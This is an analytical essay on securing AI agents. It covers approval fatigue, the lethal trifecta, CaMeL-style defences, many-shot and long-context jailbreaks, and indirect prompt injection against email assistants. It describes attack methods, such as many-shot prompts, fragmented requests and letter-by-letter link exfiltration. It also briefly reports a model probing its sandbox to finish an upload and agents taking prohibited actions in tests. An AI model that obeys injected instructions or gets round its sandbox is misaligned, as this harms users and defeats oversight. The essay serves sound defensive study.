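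Hardening continues after a full release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes retesting the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools.

A small pilot limits the damage from an undiscovered flaw because it exposes a thousand people instead of a million, but its small size also means it attracts few serious attackers. Anthropic expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents gain access to more valuable things, so a pilot that sees few attacks is weak evidence of what will happen after general release.

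### Sharing the work

In its June 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls agent security a responsibility that developers share with deployers and users. It asks developers to anticipate how others will deploy their models, assess the general risks, and keep working on defences against injection and poisoned memory. Deployers can run agents in isolated environments, give them as little access as possible, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs. Users decide what to entrust to an agent, and the potential damage grows with the permissions they grant. The Forum also assigns roles to tool suppliers and the operators of websites that agents visit.

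The best argument for involving deployers is that they know things the vendor doesn't. Anthropic points out that the seriousness of an action often depends on circumstances the model can't see. Deleting a folder is harmless if there is another copy. An accounting firm knows which folder holds the only copy of a client's tax records and which outsiders have a good reason to receive them. The firm could let its assistant send mail only to approved addresses, which would stop it from emailing those records directly to a criminal.

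But a firm that knows what an attack would cost still needs to know how likely one is to succeed. The vendor has better information about that, and Anthropic acknowledges that deployers lack standard ways to measure the danger for their own uses. Anthropic also says in its comments that market incentives are "broadly aligned" with security because large companies and regulated industries demand it, but that the incentives around connecting agents to outside tools reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly". The first claim may be true of banks and hospitals, and the second of nearly everyone else.

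The Forum's brief divides the work without saying who should bear the losses if someone doesn't do their share. This omission matters most for users, whose main job is to approve or refuse what an agent proposes.

### People who click yes

Chrome's agent asks for confirmation before it visits banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it is supposed to ask before it buys anything or sends a message. OpenAI advises Atlas users to review such requests carefully, but few people keep doing so. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone proves little, and Anthropic also had a research company test 1,053 paid participants on coding work. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 people, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about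 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The participants worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and people may be more careful with their own files. Still, the results fit the Forum's worry that some confirmation prompts create an "illusion of oversight".

The study also shows that a human adds little to an action classifier. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and people refused only six of the 116 it missed. If the two had failed independently, people would have refused about 16. Using both would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

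Anthropic responded in August 2026 by making the classifier the default, replacing constant requests for approval. Willison agreed this was the better system but noted the remaining 11% and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. Within two weeks of the switch, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a way past the new default, which in a few runs even stopped Claude from cleaning up afterwards.

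The change also weakens one use of the shared-responsibility argument. The vendor can say that a user who clicked "approve" made the decision, but that is much harder to claim when the vendor's own classifier approved the action.

### Testers who didn't volunteer

The first users of Claude for Chrome had applied to test it, but other early users had less say in whether they became testers. Altman called ChatGPT agent experimental and advised against high-stakes uses until OpenAI could "study and improve it in the wild". PC Gamer complained that OpenAI seemed content to let users discover the dangers. OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025 with one mode that kept the agent out of users' accounts and another that helped users supervise it on sensitive sites, but Fortune (2025) reported that people were already posting successful prompt injections.

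A warning lets people avoid a feature, but those who use it anyway haven't necessarily agreed to be testers. The same is true of people who accept a default. Anthropic moved new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans to the classifier unless users had chosen another setting. At first it left the classifier optional for large business customers so their administrators could review the change, which gave the most time to the customers best equipped to judge the risk.

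Even an all-volunteer pilot exposes people who never joined it, such as clients whose letters are in a participating accountant's inbox.

### Leaks that a patch can't undo

An update can protect every user from future attacks, but it can't retrieve tax records that an earlier attack sent out. Vendors know that some harm can't be undone. Anthropic graded the harm in real Claude Code sessions on a scale of 0 to 10, giving 0 to overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a working database, and 10 to leaking a company's entire source code. Parker says that Google prioritizes attacks that could do lasting harm in its continuous testing, such as those that make payments or steal passwords.

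Hardening in use makes most sense for features whose mistakes people can reverse. If the assistant moves a meeting to the wrong day, someone can move it back. A leak can't be undone, so the harm depends on the time between the first successful attack and the fix, including the time before anyone notices. If a hidden attack exposes ten clients' records a day and nobody notices for a month, about 300 clients will be affected even if the vendor fixes the flaw within a day of hearing about it.

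Anthropic makes an exception for the action whose harm it would find hardest to repair. It designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

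## The case for withholding dangerous combinations of features

Anthropic refuses to let its classifier approve leaks, and some security researchers would apply a similar rule to AI agents in general. They argue that any attack success rate above zero is too high when an attacker can keep trying, so security has to come from limiting what an agent can do, however well its model resists manipulation.

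Willison has made this case most persistently. In web security, a defence that works 99% of the time counts as a failure, because attackers look for the other 1%. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) expects that attackers would break into systems within moments if protections against SQL injection failed that often.

Cheap attempts make this argument stronger. Suppose an injected email costs a tenth of a cent to send and each successful theft brings in $500. The attack is profitable if more than one email in 500,000 works, so a defence that stops 99.9% of them still leaves it very profitable. The attacker doesn't need to try the same victim twice. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a test in which single attempts against that model succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, one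 email to each of 10,000 firms would compromise about 20.

Retrying does carry some risk for the attacker. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an injection, so a firm that logs failed tool calls may notice them early. Logging helps against someone who keeps probing one firm, but not against someone who practises on their own copy of the product first.

David C considers models inherently confusable, and therefore advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text to a model can use its tools, and to constrain those tools with ordinary software. The article endorses a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An accounting firm wouldn't let a stranger search its client files, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search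 them either. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites, and which took a decade of breaches to bring about safer defaults.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The last two correspond to the source and sink in OpenAI's analysis. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the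 route for sending data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It allows an unsupervised agent to combine at most two of three properties in any one session: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A task that needs all three requires a human supervisor or another reliable check. The rule is broader than the trifecta because it also covers changing things. For example, an assistant that can delete files but can't send anything out doesn't have the full trifecta, yet a hostile email could still make it wipe a client's records.

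Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, warned in a talk that some attacks need only two of the properties, and called both rules helpful heuristics rather than complete defences (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). An assistant that can read mail and files but can't act could still put a thief's account number in its summary of an invoice, and an accountant might then pay the thief. Meta's rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers, which Meta considers a less serious consequence of injection, but it could be as serious as a leak for an accountant about to make a large payment.

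### Which restriction stops the theft?

Suppose the accounting firm's assistant can use email, open web pages and read a folder of client files. A stranger's email contains hidden instructions to find a client's tax return and send it to an outside address. Removing one tool may not help much, because email alone provides all three parts of the trifecta.

| Restriction | Effect on the theft | What the firm loses |
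|---|---|---|
| No client files | The attacker can still steal anything in the mailbox, including attached returns | Answers based on client records |
| No web pages | The assistant can still email the return | Research on tax rules |
| No sending email | The assistant can still put stolen data into a web address and open it | Automatic replies |
| Only approved senders, files and websites | The hidden text never arrives, unless the attacker controls an approved source | Help with new clients and open web research |
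| No private mail or files | There is nothing worth stealing | Most of the reason for having the assistant |
| Email only to approved recipients, and no web requests that could carry data out | The hidden text arrives, but the return can't leave | Automatic replies to new contacts, and most web forms |

The last restriction probably suits the firm best, because the assistant can still summarise every message, search the files and draft replies to new clients for a person to send. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, likewise considers the ability to send data out the easiest feature to restrict without making an agent much less useful.

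Finding every route by which an agent can leak data is harder than it looks, as cases from 2026 in Willison's posts show. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had the seemingly harmless ability to email its own user without approval, but opening such an email could load an outside image and send data out in the request. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of web domains, but one was Anthropic's own, so an attacker could have the agent upload files there to the attacker's account.

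In the third case, the Claude chatbot's browsing tool could open addresses that came from the user or a search, and links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name, home city and employer by following those links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

So a fixed restriction doesn't guarantee a success rate of zero either, because its designers may overlook a route. But once they know about a route, they can close it completely. If the software blocks a link, the tool can't follow it, however Paul rewords his page.

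### CaMeL fixes the plan before any mail arrives

Restricting recipients does not stop the model from following other instructions in a hostile email. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, introduces CaMeL, which prevents an email's contents from determining which actions the agent takes. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant into two models, one that plans and one that reads.

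Suppose the accountant asks the assistant to send Ms Ortega the tax return she requested in her last email. CaMeL would handle this in five steps:

1. The planning model receives the accountant's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language: fetch the email, extract the document's name and Ortega's address, fetch the document, and send it.
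2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planner.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. This model must return its answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from that data inherits the labels, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is also untrusted.
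5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policies. It might send the return to an address in the client records but ask the accountant about one that appears only in the email.

Hidden text in Ortega's email can't add a step to the program, because the planner never receives that text. This is about as close as an agent comes to a parameterised query. The text could still cause the quarantined model to return a thief's address instead of Ortega's. Debenedetti and colleagues found that gap in Willison's original proposal and added the labels to close it.

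How well the labels work depends on the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain these policies and may tire of approval requests. The policies also apply to one action at a time, so CaMeL alone would detect a problem only on reaching the step that causes it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the whole program before it starts. It maps the paths the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, for example by cutting a computer off from the network without approval. It returns any such path to the planner, which can then repair the program.

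### How much work still gets done

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts, and injections that try to hijack them. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests support the claim about attacks much better than the claim about tasks.

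*AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. CaMeL cut successful attacks from 30.7% to zero, but it also cut completed tasks from 63.5% to 30.0%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw's own defence completed 59. Both papers promote rivals to CaMeL, so their researchers had little reason to make it perform as well as it could. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the newer GPT-5.4-mini completed 77.2% of tasks without CaMeL and 52.6% with it, and 1.8% of attacks still succeeded with it.

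The loss seems to shrink as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carry out together. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because an agent with CaMeL can follow only paths the planner set out in advance, while an agent without it can change its approach when it finds something unexpected.

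Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that giving every agent its own CaMeL doesn't stop every attack. An agent that correctly treats a database entry as untrusted may quote it in a message to a second agent, which treats the whole message as a trusted request. In their demonstration, an injection among job applications led the last agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The rate fell to zero when messages between agents carried instructions and data separately, but this lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by about a further 3 points.

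Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen lose more of their ability to complete tasks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. With CaMeL, the agent completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 when allowed five attempts. The planner has to prepare for every pop-up and login page without seeing the screen, so its programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo.

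Attackers could exploit those preparations. A typical program includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, and Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could send the agent to a malicious site. They call this branch steering because the attacker can't add steps but can influence which existing ones the agent takes. Neither of the extra checks they tried reliably stopped it.

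Designs with looser restrictions complete more tasks. *Kairos* (2026), which enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the rest of the system, cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. It completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL completed fewer than half. A 2.7% success rate for attacks still fails Willison's standard. Kairos also completed only 37.1% of more open-ended tasks during attacks, compared with 55.5% without protection. *AgentDyn* (2026) had already found that defences that looked usable on AgentDojo reduced task completion much more on open-ended tasks.

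### Do customers need all three?

Vendors can reply that people buy general-purpose assistants because they don't want to decide in advance what an assistant may do. Some researchers who favour restrictions accept that they would remove this flexibility. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

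OpenAI has made the restriction optional. Its Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described it as a tool for people at elevated risk and "not meant for everyone", because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison approved of the design but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. Because the mode is optional, the accounting firm decides whether to use it, and the clients whose records are at stake do not.

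Supporters of restriction answer that most tasks don't need all three properties at once. Meta gives the examples of a research agent that browses freely but has no access to the user's accounts, and a coding agent that works on internal systems but reads only trusted material. An agent's permissions can also change during a session, so that it searches the web first and then loses its ability to communicate before it opens private files. An accountant could use such an agent to research a tax rule and then apply it to a client's return. But text from the web would still be in the context window, so the agent must not regain its ability to communicate afterwards. Starting a new session is safer, if no memory carries the text across.

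Meta's examples are hypothetical, and it concedes that some popular uses don't fit, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. Foerster and colleagues offer some indirect support, since they found that many tasks that seemed to require constant attention to the screen could be planned in advance. CaMeL's results probably overstate how much usefulness simpler restrictions would sacrifice, because its agents often fail by planning too rigidly. A firm that only limits where its assistant can send data avoids that problem. An assistant whose whole job is to answer strangers using private records would lose the most usefulness.

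Users can also create a dangerous combination from tools that are safe separately. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools, encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. Willison thinks vendors can't protect these users, who have to avoid the trifecta themselves. That is a lot to expect of an accountant who only wants to connect a calendar. Meta suggests a better approach, in which each tool declares which of the three properties it has so that the software can block a risky combination or ask for approval.

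### After the robustness gains of 2026

Models became much harder to hijack during 2026. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) credited the vendors' training but still advised against using such a system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

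The statistics support that caution. Even if the 6,000 attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, there would be about a 5% chance that all of them would fail when the true success rate was 0.05%. At a 0.05% success rate, 100,000 emails would lead to about 50 thefts.

None of 720 injections worked against Claude Code's automatic mode in a test Anthropic had commissioned. In August, after that result, an Anthropic employee joked that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wrote that he wanted to believe it, but resolved to "double down" on finding ways to run agents without access to anything that could cause harm. Later that month, after Rehberger's bypass, Willison agreed that agents at risk of attack are safe only in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys within reach.

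Schneier wrote in July that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. David C's argument would also hold if scores improved, because it is based on the lack of a boundary between instructions and data.

Meta's rule applies only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", but Meta doesn't specify what success rate would count as reliable.

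## Does a longer context window weaken safety training?

At the start of 2023, a language model could typically read about 4,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a long essay. Little more than a year later, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), some could read a million or more, the length of several long novels. xAI's Grok 4 Fast, released in 2025, accepts two million. Longer contexts let buyers give a model an entire codebase or a client's complete file without first picking out the relevant parts, or teach it a task by pasting in hundreds of worked examples.

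Some models can't use their full advertised context window. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) took tasks that several AI agents could already do and added up to 200,000 tokens of other text. Grok 4 Fast failed even the harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, a tenth of its stated limit. But models could still learn from pasted examples well enough for attackers to exploit this ability.

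### Training by example

Models can learn a task from examples in a prompt without further training, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Many-shot jailbreaking uses such examples to teach a model to misbehave. The attacker writes a long, made-up conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the question they want answered.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the paper by Anil, Durmus and colleagues behind Anthropic's post, tested this on Claude 2.0 with requests that ranged from insults to violent and deceitful content. Five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. On the most serious requests, the rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The researchers also gave Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B a personality questionnaire, and about 128 examples were enough to make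 the models give malevolent answers.

The examples didn't have to match the final question. When the researchers wanted help with deception, a mixture of examples from every other category worked about as well as examples of deception. Examples of discrimination alone failed, so the attack needs variety as well as length.

The plain version of the attack requires API access, because ordinary chat websites don't let users insert made-up assistant replies.

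### A curve that training moved but didn't flatten

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after n examples, and E is an average over many requests. The left side is large when harmful replies are unlikely and zero when they are certain. C sets the height of the curve, α sets how quickly it falls as examples accumulate, and K is the level it would approach with unlimited examples.

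If K is zero, going from n₁ to n₂ examples multiplies the left side by (n₁/n₂)^α. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.5, C is 10 and the harmful reply is a single word. With 16 examples, the left side is 10/4 = 2.5, so the typical probability of the harmful reply is about 8%. With 256 examples, the left side is 10/16 = 0.625, and the probability is about 54%.

A vendor could respond by raising C or lowering α. The table shows the result of doubling C or halving α in this example.

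| Examples in the prompt | Original model | C doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 3% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 17% |

The two changes give equally good results in a test with 16 examples. But doubling C only forces the attacker to use four times as many examples, and those will fit if the vendor also makes the context window four times as long. If the window grew from 4,000 tokens to a million, C would have to rise almost sixteenfold to stop a prompt that fills the window from becoming more effective.

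Anil and colleagues found that both supervised training and reinforcement learning made harmful replies less likely at the start but left α largely unchanged, much as in the "C doubled" column. Training models specifically to resist many-shot prompts of up to ten examples had the same result. Such training could be enough to protect a model with a short window, though combining the attack with another jailbreak reduced the number of examples needed.

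The likely reason is that the attack uses the same ability as legitimate learning from examples. Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, also followed power laws, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from both harmless and harmful examples. If one mechanism drives both, a vendor that lowers α for harmful examples risks making the model worse at learning from legitimate ones, which buyers want from a long window. Anil and colleagues treat the shared mechanism as a hypothesis, and they don't rule out that a different kind of training could weaken one kind of learning without the other.

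### Warnings around the prompt

Anthropic acknowledged that a shorter window would prevent the attack entirely, but didn't want to take the benefits of long inputs away from users. It had more success changing prompts before they reached the model. In one test that used 205 examples and asked for help with deception, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

The paper shows that the fall to 2% came from simple warnings, placed before and after the prompt, that someone might be trying to jailbreak the model. Adding examples of refusals instead lowered the rate only to 54%. Anthropic's post describes this family of defences as classifying and modifying prompts, which sounds more like a filter that screens out attacks.

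The 2% figure is impressive, but it comes from a single category of requests, and the researchers left the effect on ordinary users' prompts for later work. The warnings are also part of the same text sequence as the attack, so an attacker who knew about them could write examples in which the assistant reads such a warning and answers anyway.

### When harmless filler is enough

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that harmless examples often help the attack, which they shouldn't do if it works by teaching. They tested Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and 50 clearly harmful requests. The attack success rate depended mainly on the prompt's length, whether they filled a given length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Harmless questions and answers often worked as well as harmful ones, and in Llama models they worked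 better. Even "Lorem Ipsum", a meaningless placeholder text, was sometimes enough.

The success curves also typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, whereas under a power law they would rise steadily.

This conflicts with the first explanation less than it seems to. Most of these tests began by instructing the model to misbehave, so the filler only had to weaken the model's resistance to that instruction. When the instruction was safe, the models mostly stayed safe until the prompt was close to its maximum length.

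Kim and colleagues also tested a Llama model from before its instruction training. Harmful examples made it more dangerous but harmless ones didn't, as Anil and colleagues would predict. The instruction-trained version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so the model may have learned to recognise the attack's usual content without becoming safer at long context lengths in general.

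In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the malicious instruction and surrounded harmful requests with innocent text on a related subject. This raised the attack success rate from 23.7% to 58.8% for a small Llama model and from 23% to 29% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but slightly lowered it for a Mistral model, which became worse at the harmful tasks. Unrelated filler had much less effect, so length alone does not explain the results.

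Shah and colleagues also found that models were safer when the request came after the filler, so they suggest that software put the user's request at the end of the prompt. This defence is easy for a deployer whose software combines a request with documents, but it doesn't protect against a user who pastes everything into one message.

Content still matters to attackers too. *PANDAS*, a 2025 refinement of many-shot jailbreaking, worked better than the plain version on open models because it changed the content of the imaginary conversations.

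### Newer models differ widely

*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) uses many-shot jailbreaking as a baseline for a new attack. Its results with 256 examples, averaged over two sets of harmful requests, vary greatly.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% |

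All five models could read the whole prompt, so a long window alone doesn't make a model vulnerable. Vendors have since replaced several of them, so the figures are weak evidence of how the newest models would perform.

A score of zero at 256 examples doesn't guarantee safety in longer prompts either. These prompts used up to about 100,000 tokens on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or about 400 per example, so a million-token window could hold about 2,500 examples. The power law is useful here because it is based on probabilities, which can show risk rising before any attack succeeds, while a count of successes would stay at zero until one did.

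In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests in up to 64,000 tokens of text and ended with a neutral instruction to put the information together. When the text contained the whole request in one place, 15 models responded safely 95% of the time on average. When the researchers split it into two fragments, the average fell to 45%. The models could piece together harmless requests split the same way, so they weren't simply failing to find the fragments.

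Splitting the request reduced safe responses more than adding length did. Splitting alone lowered the average rate of safe responses from 100% to 60%, and 64,000 tokens of filler lowered it by another 15 percentage points. The effect of filler varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 fell from 87% to 82% as the filler grew, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 33% to 2%. Giving models more time to reason helped, but it cost more and didn't eliminate the failures.

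Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its results help check the two explanations. The model responded safely every time to a complete harmful request buried in 64,000 tokens of text, yet usually complied after 256 examples of compliance. The studies used different prompts and judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that, for this model, the content of the context window matters far more than the amount of text in it.

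Agents are less predictable. As Hadeliya and colleagues added random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusals started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about half the original level according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing most harmful tasks. Fewer refusals didn't make Grok more dangerous at 200,000 tokens, because it could no longer complete the harmful tasks. That protection will disappear as vendors make long windows work better.

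### Long conversations and long jobs

A context window can also fill up gradually. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had three open models each talk to a second copy of itself, which played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful goals. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first turn to 38–61% by the 11th and 15–44% by the 101st. It continued to fall even as the user's messages became milder.

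Salmani and Lewis suspect that the model's earlier concessions encouraged later ones. This would resemble many-shot jailbreaking, except that the model wrote the examples of compliance itself. The experiment can't separate the effect of a longer record from that of more attempts to persuade. It also covers only two harmful requests and fairly small models.

Tests of stronger models don't show the same steady decline. *ADVERSA* (2026) examined 15 conversations with Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 models. An automated attacker succeeded four times, three of them in the first round and the other after two rounds. A sample this small could easily miss a gradual weakening, but the successful attacks didn't need long conversations.

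*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as tool-using agents in exchanges averaging 14.7 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out prohibited actions in 2% of runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41%. Some failures came only after several safe steps, so a single-prompt test would have missed them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) likewise found that many agents that scored excellently on single-turn tests drifted from their goals under pressure from a long context, and it recommended simulating long jobs before deployment.

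A long job can go wrong for reasons other than a full context window. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model sometimes fell into a spiral of errors, but these breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the window was.

A longer window can even make an agent safer. When a job no longer fits in the window, software has to compress the earlier text, and according to the survey, this may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up recently. For example, if an accountant tells an assistant on Monday never to email tax returns, a summary of Monday's work might leave that out by Thursday. A window that held the whole week would still contain the instruction.

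OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". One test used attackers that changed their approach over several turns and that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. OpenAI ran this test without the public product's safeguards, so the improvement came from the model itself. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

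These results are good evidence that training can still make models much more robust, but not that α has fallen. The multi-turn test plots success against the number of attempts an attacker makes, not the length of each attempt. To show that longer prompts no longer help attackers, OpenAI would need to repeat the same attacks at, say, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens.

Vendors are also adapting their safeguards to longer tasks. OpenAI now argues that checking an agent's actions one at a time isn't enough for jobs that last hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence doesn't. In its example, which involved no attacker, a model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox to finish an upload that earlier models had given up on.

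### More text from strangers

Longer windows would create risk even if they had no effect on refusals. Suppose one in every 1,000 messages to an accounting firm contains hidden instructions. An assistant that reads one message has a 0.1% chance of encountering them. If it reads a month's mail, say 400 messages, the chance rises to about 33%. How often the instructions then work depends on how well the model resists indirect prompt injection.

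This risk comes from outsiders, not from users seeking forbidden help, so stronger refusals don't reduce it. Teaching the model to refuse dangerous chemistry questions even after 256 bad examples wouldn't protect the accounting firm. An assistant that opened only the messages a task requires would help the firm more.

### An old attack with more room

Many-shot jailbreaking extends an older attack, although Anil and colleagues call long contexts a "rich new attack surface". Researchers had described versions with a few examples in 2023, and the success rate follows the same curve from those to the longer ones. The fragmented requests in Fu and colleagues' tests also worked without any filler. Longer windows still made a practical difference for vendors, since an attack that failed with five examples became reliable with 256, and 256 full-length answers could not fit into a 4,000-token window.

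The short version of the attack was already public, so a vendor could have tested it at each new length before extending its context window. Outsiders could run the basic attack too, but only once they had access to the model. Even then, they couldn't make some of the most informative measurements. Google's models didn't provide the probabilities needed to measure the power law, and only a developer could measure the curve at successive stages of training, as Anil and colleagues did at Anthropic. They demonstrated the attack on Claude 2.0, which was already on sale, and Anthropic says it briefed other developers before publishing.

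The attack had been public for about a year and a half when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so He and Li's result for that model can't be explained by the attack being unknown. Anthropic may have relied on safeguards outside the model for the most dangerous requests, or decided that a stronger defence would too severely limit the model's ability to learn from users' examples.

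## Can a model that uses tools learn to ignore injected instructions?

An email assistant that ignored every instruction in the messages it read would be safe from injection but not much use. If a client emails an accountant asking for letters to go to a new address, the accountant will usually want the assistant to update the client's records. A coding agent has to follow the setup steps in a project's documentation. Vendors therefore have to train a model to recognise which instructions its user would want it to follow, while attackers write injections that resemble those instructions.

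Models became much better at ignoring injected instructions between late 2025 and autumn 2026, and the best ones now resist almost all the attacks in some standard tests. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 resisted more than 99% of attempts by an automated attacker. But in results Anthropic published in September, a newer version of that attacker succeeded in nine out of ten attempts against the same model.

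### From a marketing email to a missed deadline

In 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that text planted on a web page could steer a chatbot. The same kind of text can now make an agent act. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe an attack on an assistant that manages email:

1. The attacker sends the user what looks like a marketing email. It contains an instruction to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave it out of any summary.
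2. The user asks the assistant to check for urgent emails.
3. The model fetches the latest mail, so the attacker's message enters its token sequence.
4. The model predicts what should come next. If the planted text looks enough like a legitimate instruction, the likeliest continuation is a command to mark the deadline email as read.
5. The software executes that command, because it is in the right format and the user has given the assistant access to the mailbox.
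6. The model summarises the other messages, and the user misses the deadline.

The system works as its designers intended in every step except step 4. If the model treats the planted text as part of an advertisement, the attack ends at that step. The harmful command is also hard to spot afterwards, because the assistant routinely marks messages as read.

### What each tool adds

A model with a browser can read text that anyone can post. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, one instruction planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes the page.

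Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a mouse. The attacker's text may then be part of an image, and the agent's actions are harder to check. Ordinary software can compare the recipient in an email command with a list of approved addresses, but it can't determine what a click will do from the click's position alone. In results Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent was operating a screen, 0.3% when it was coding, and never when it was using other tools.

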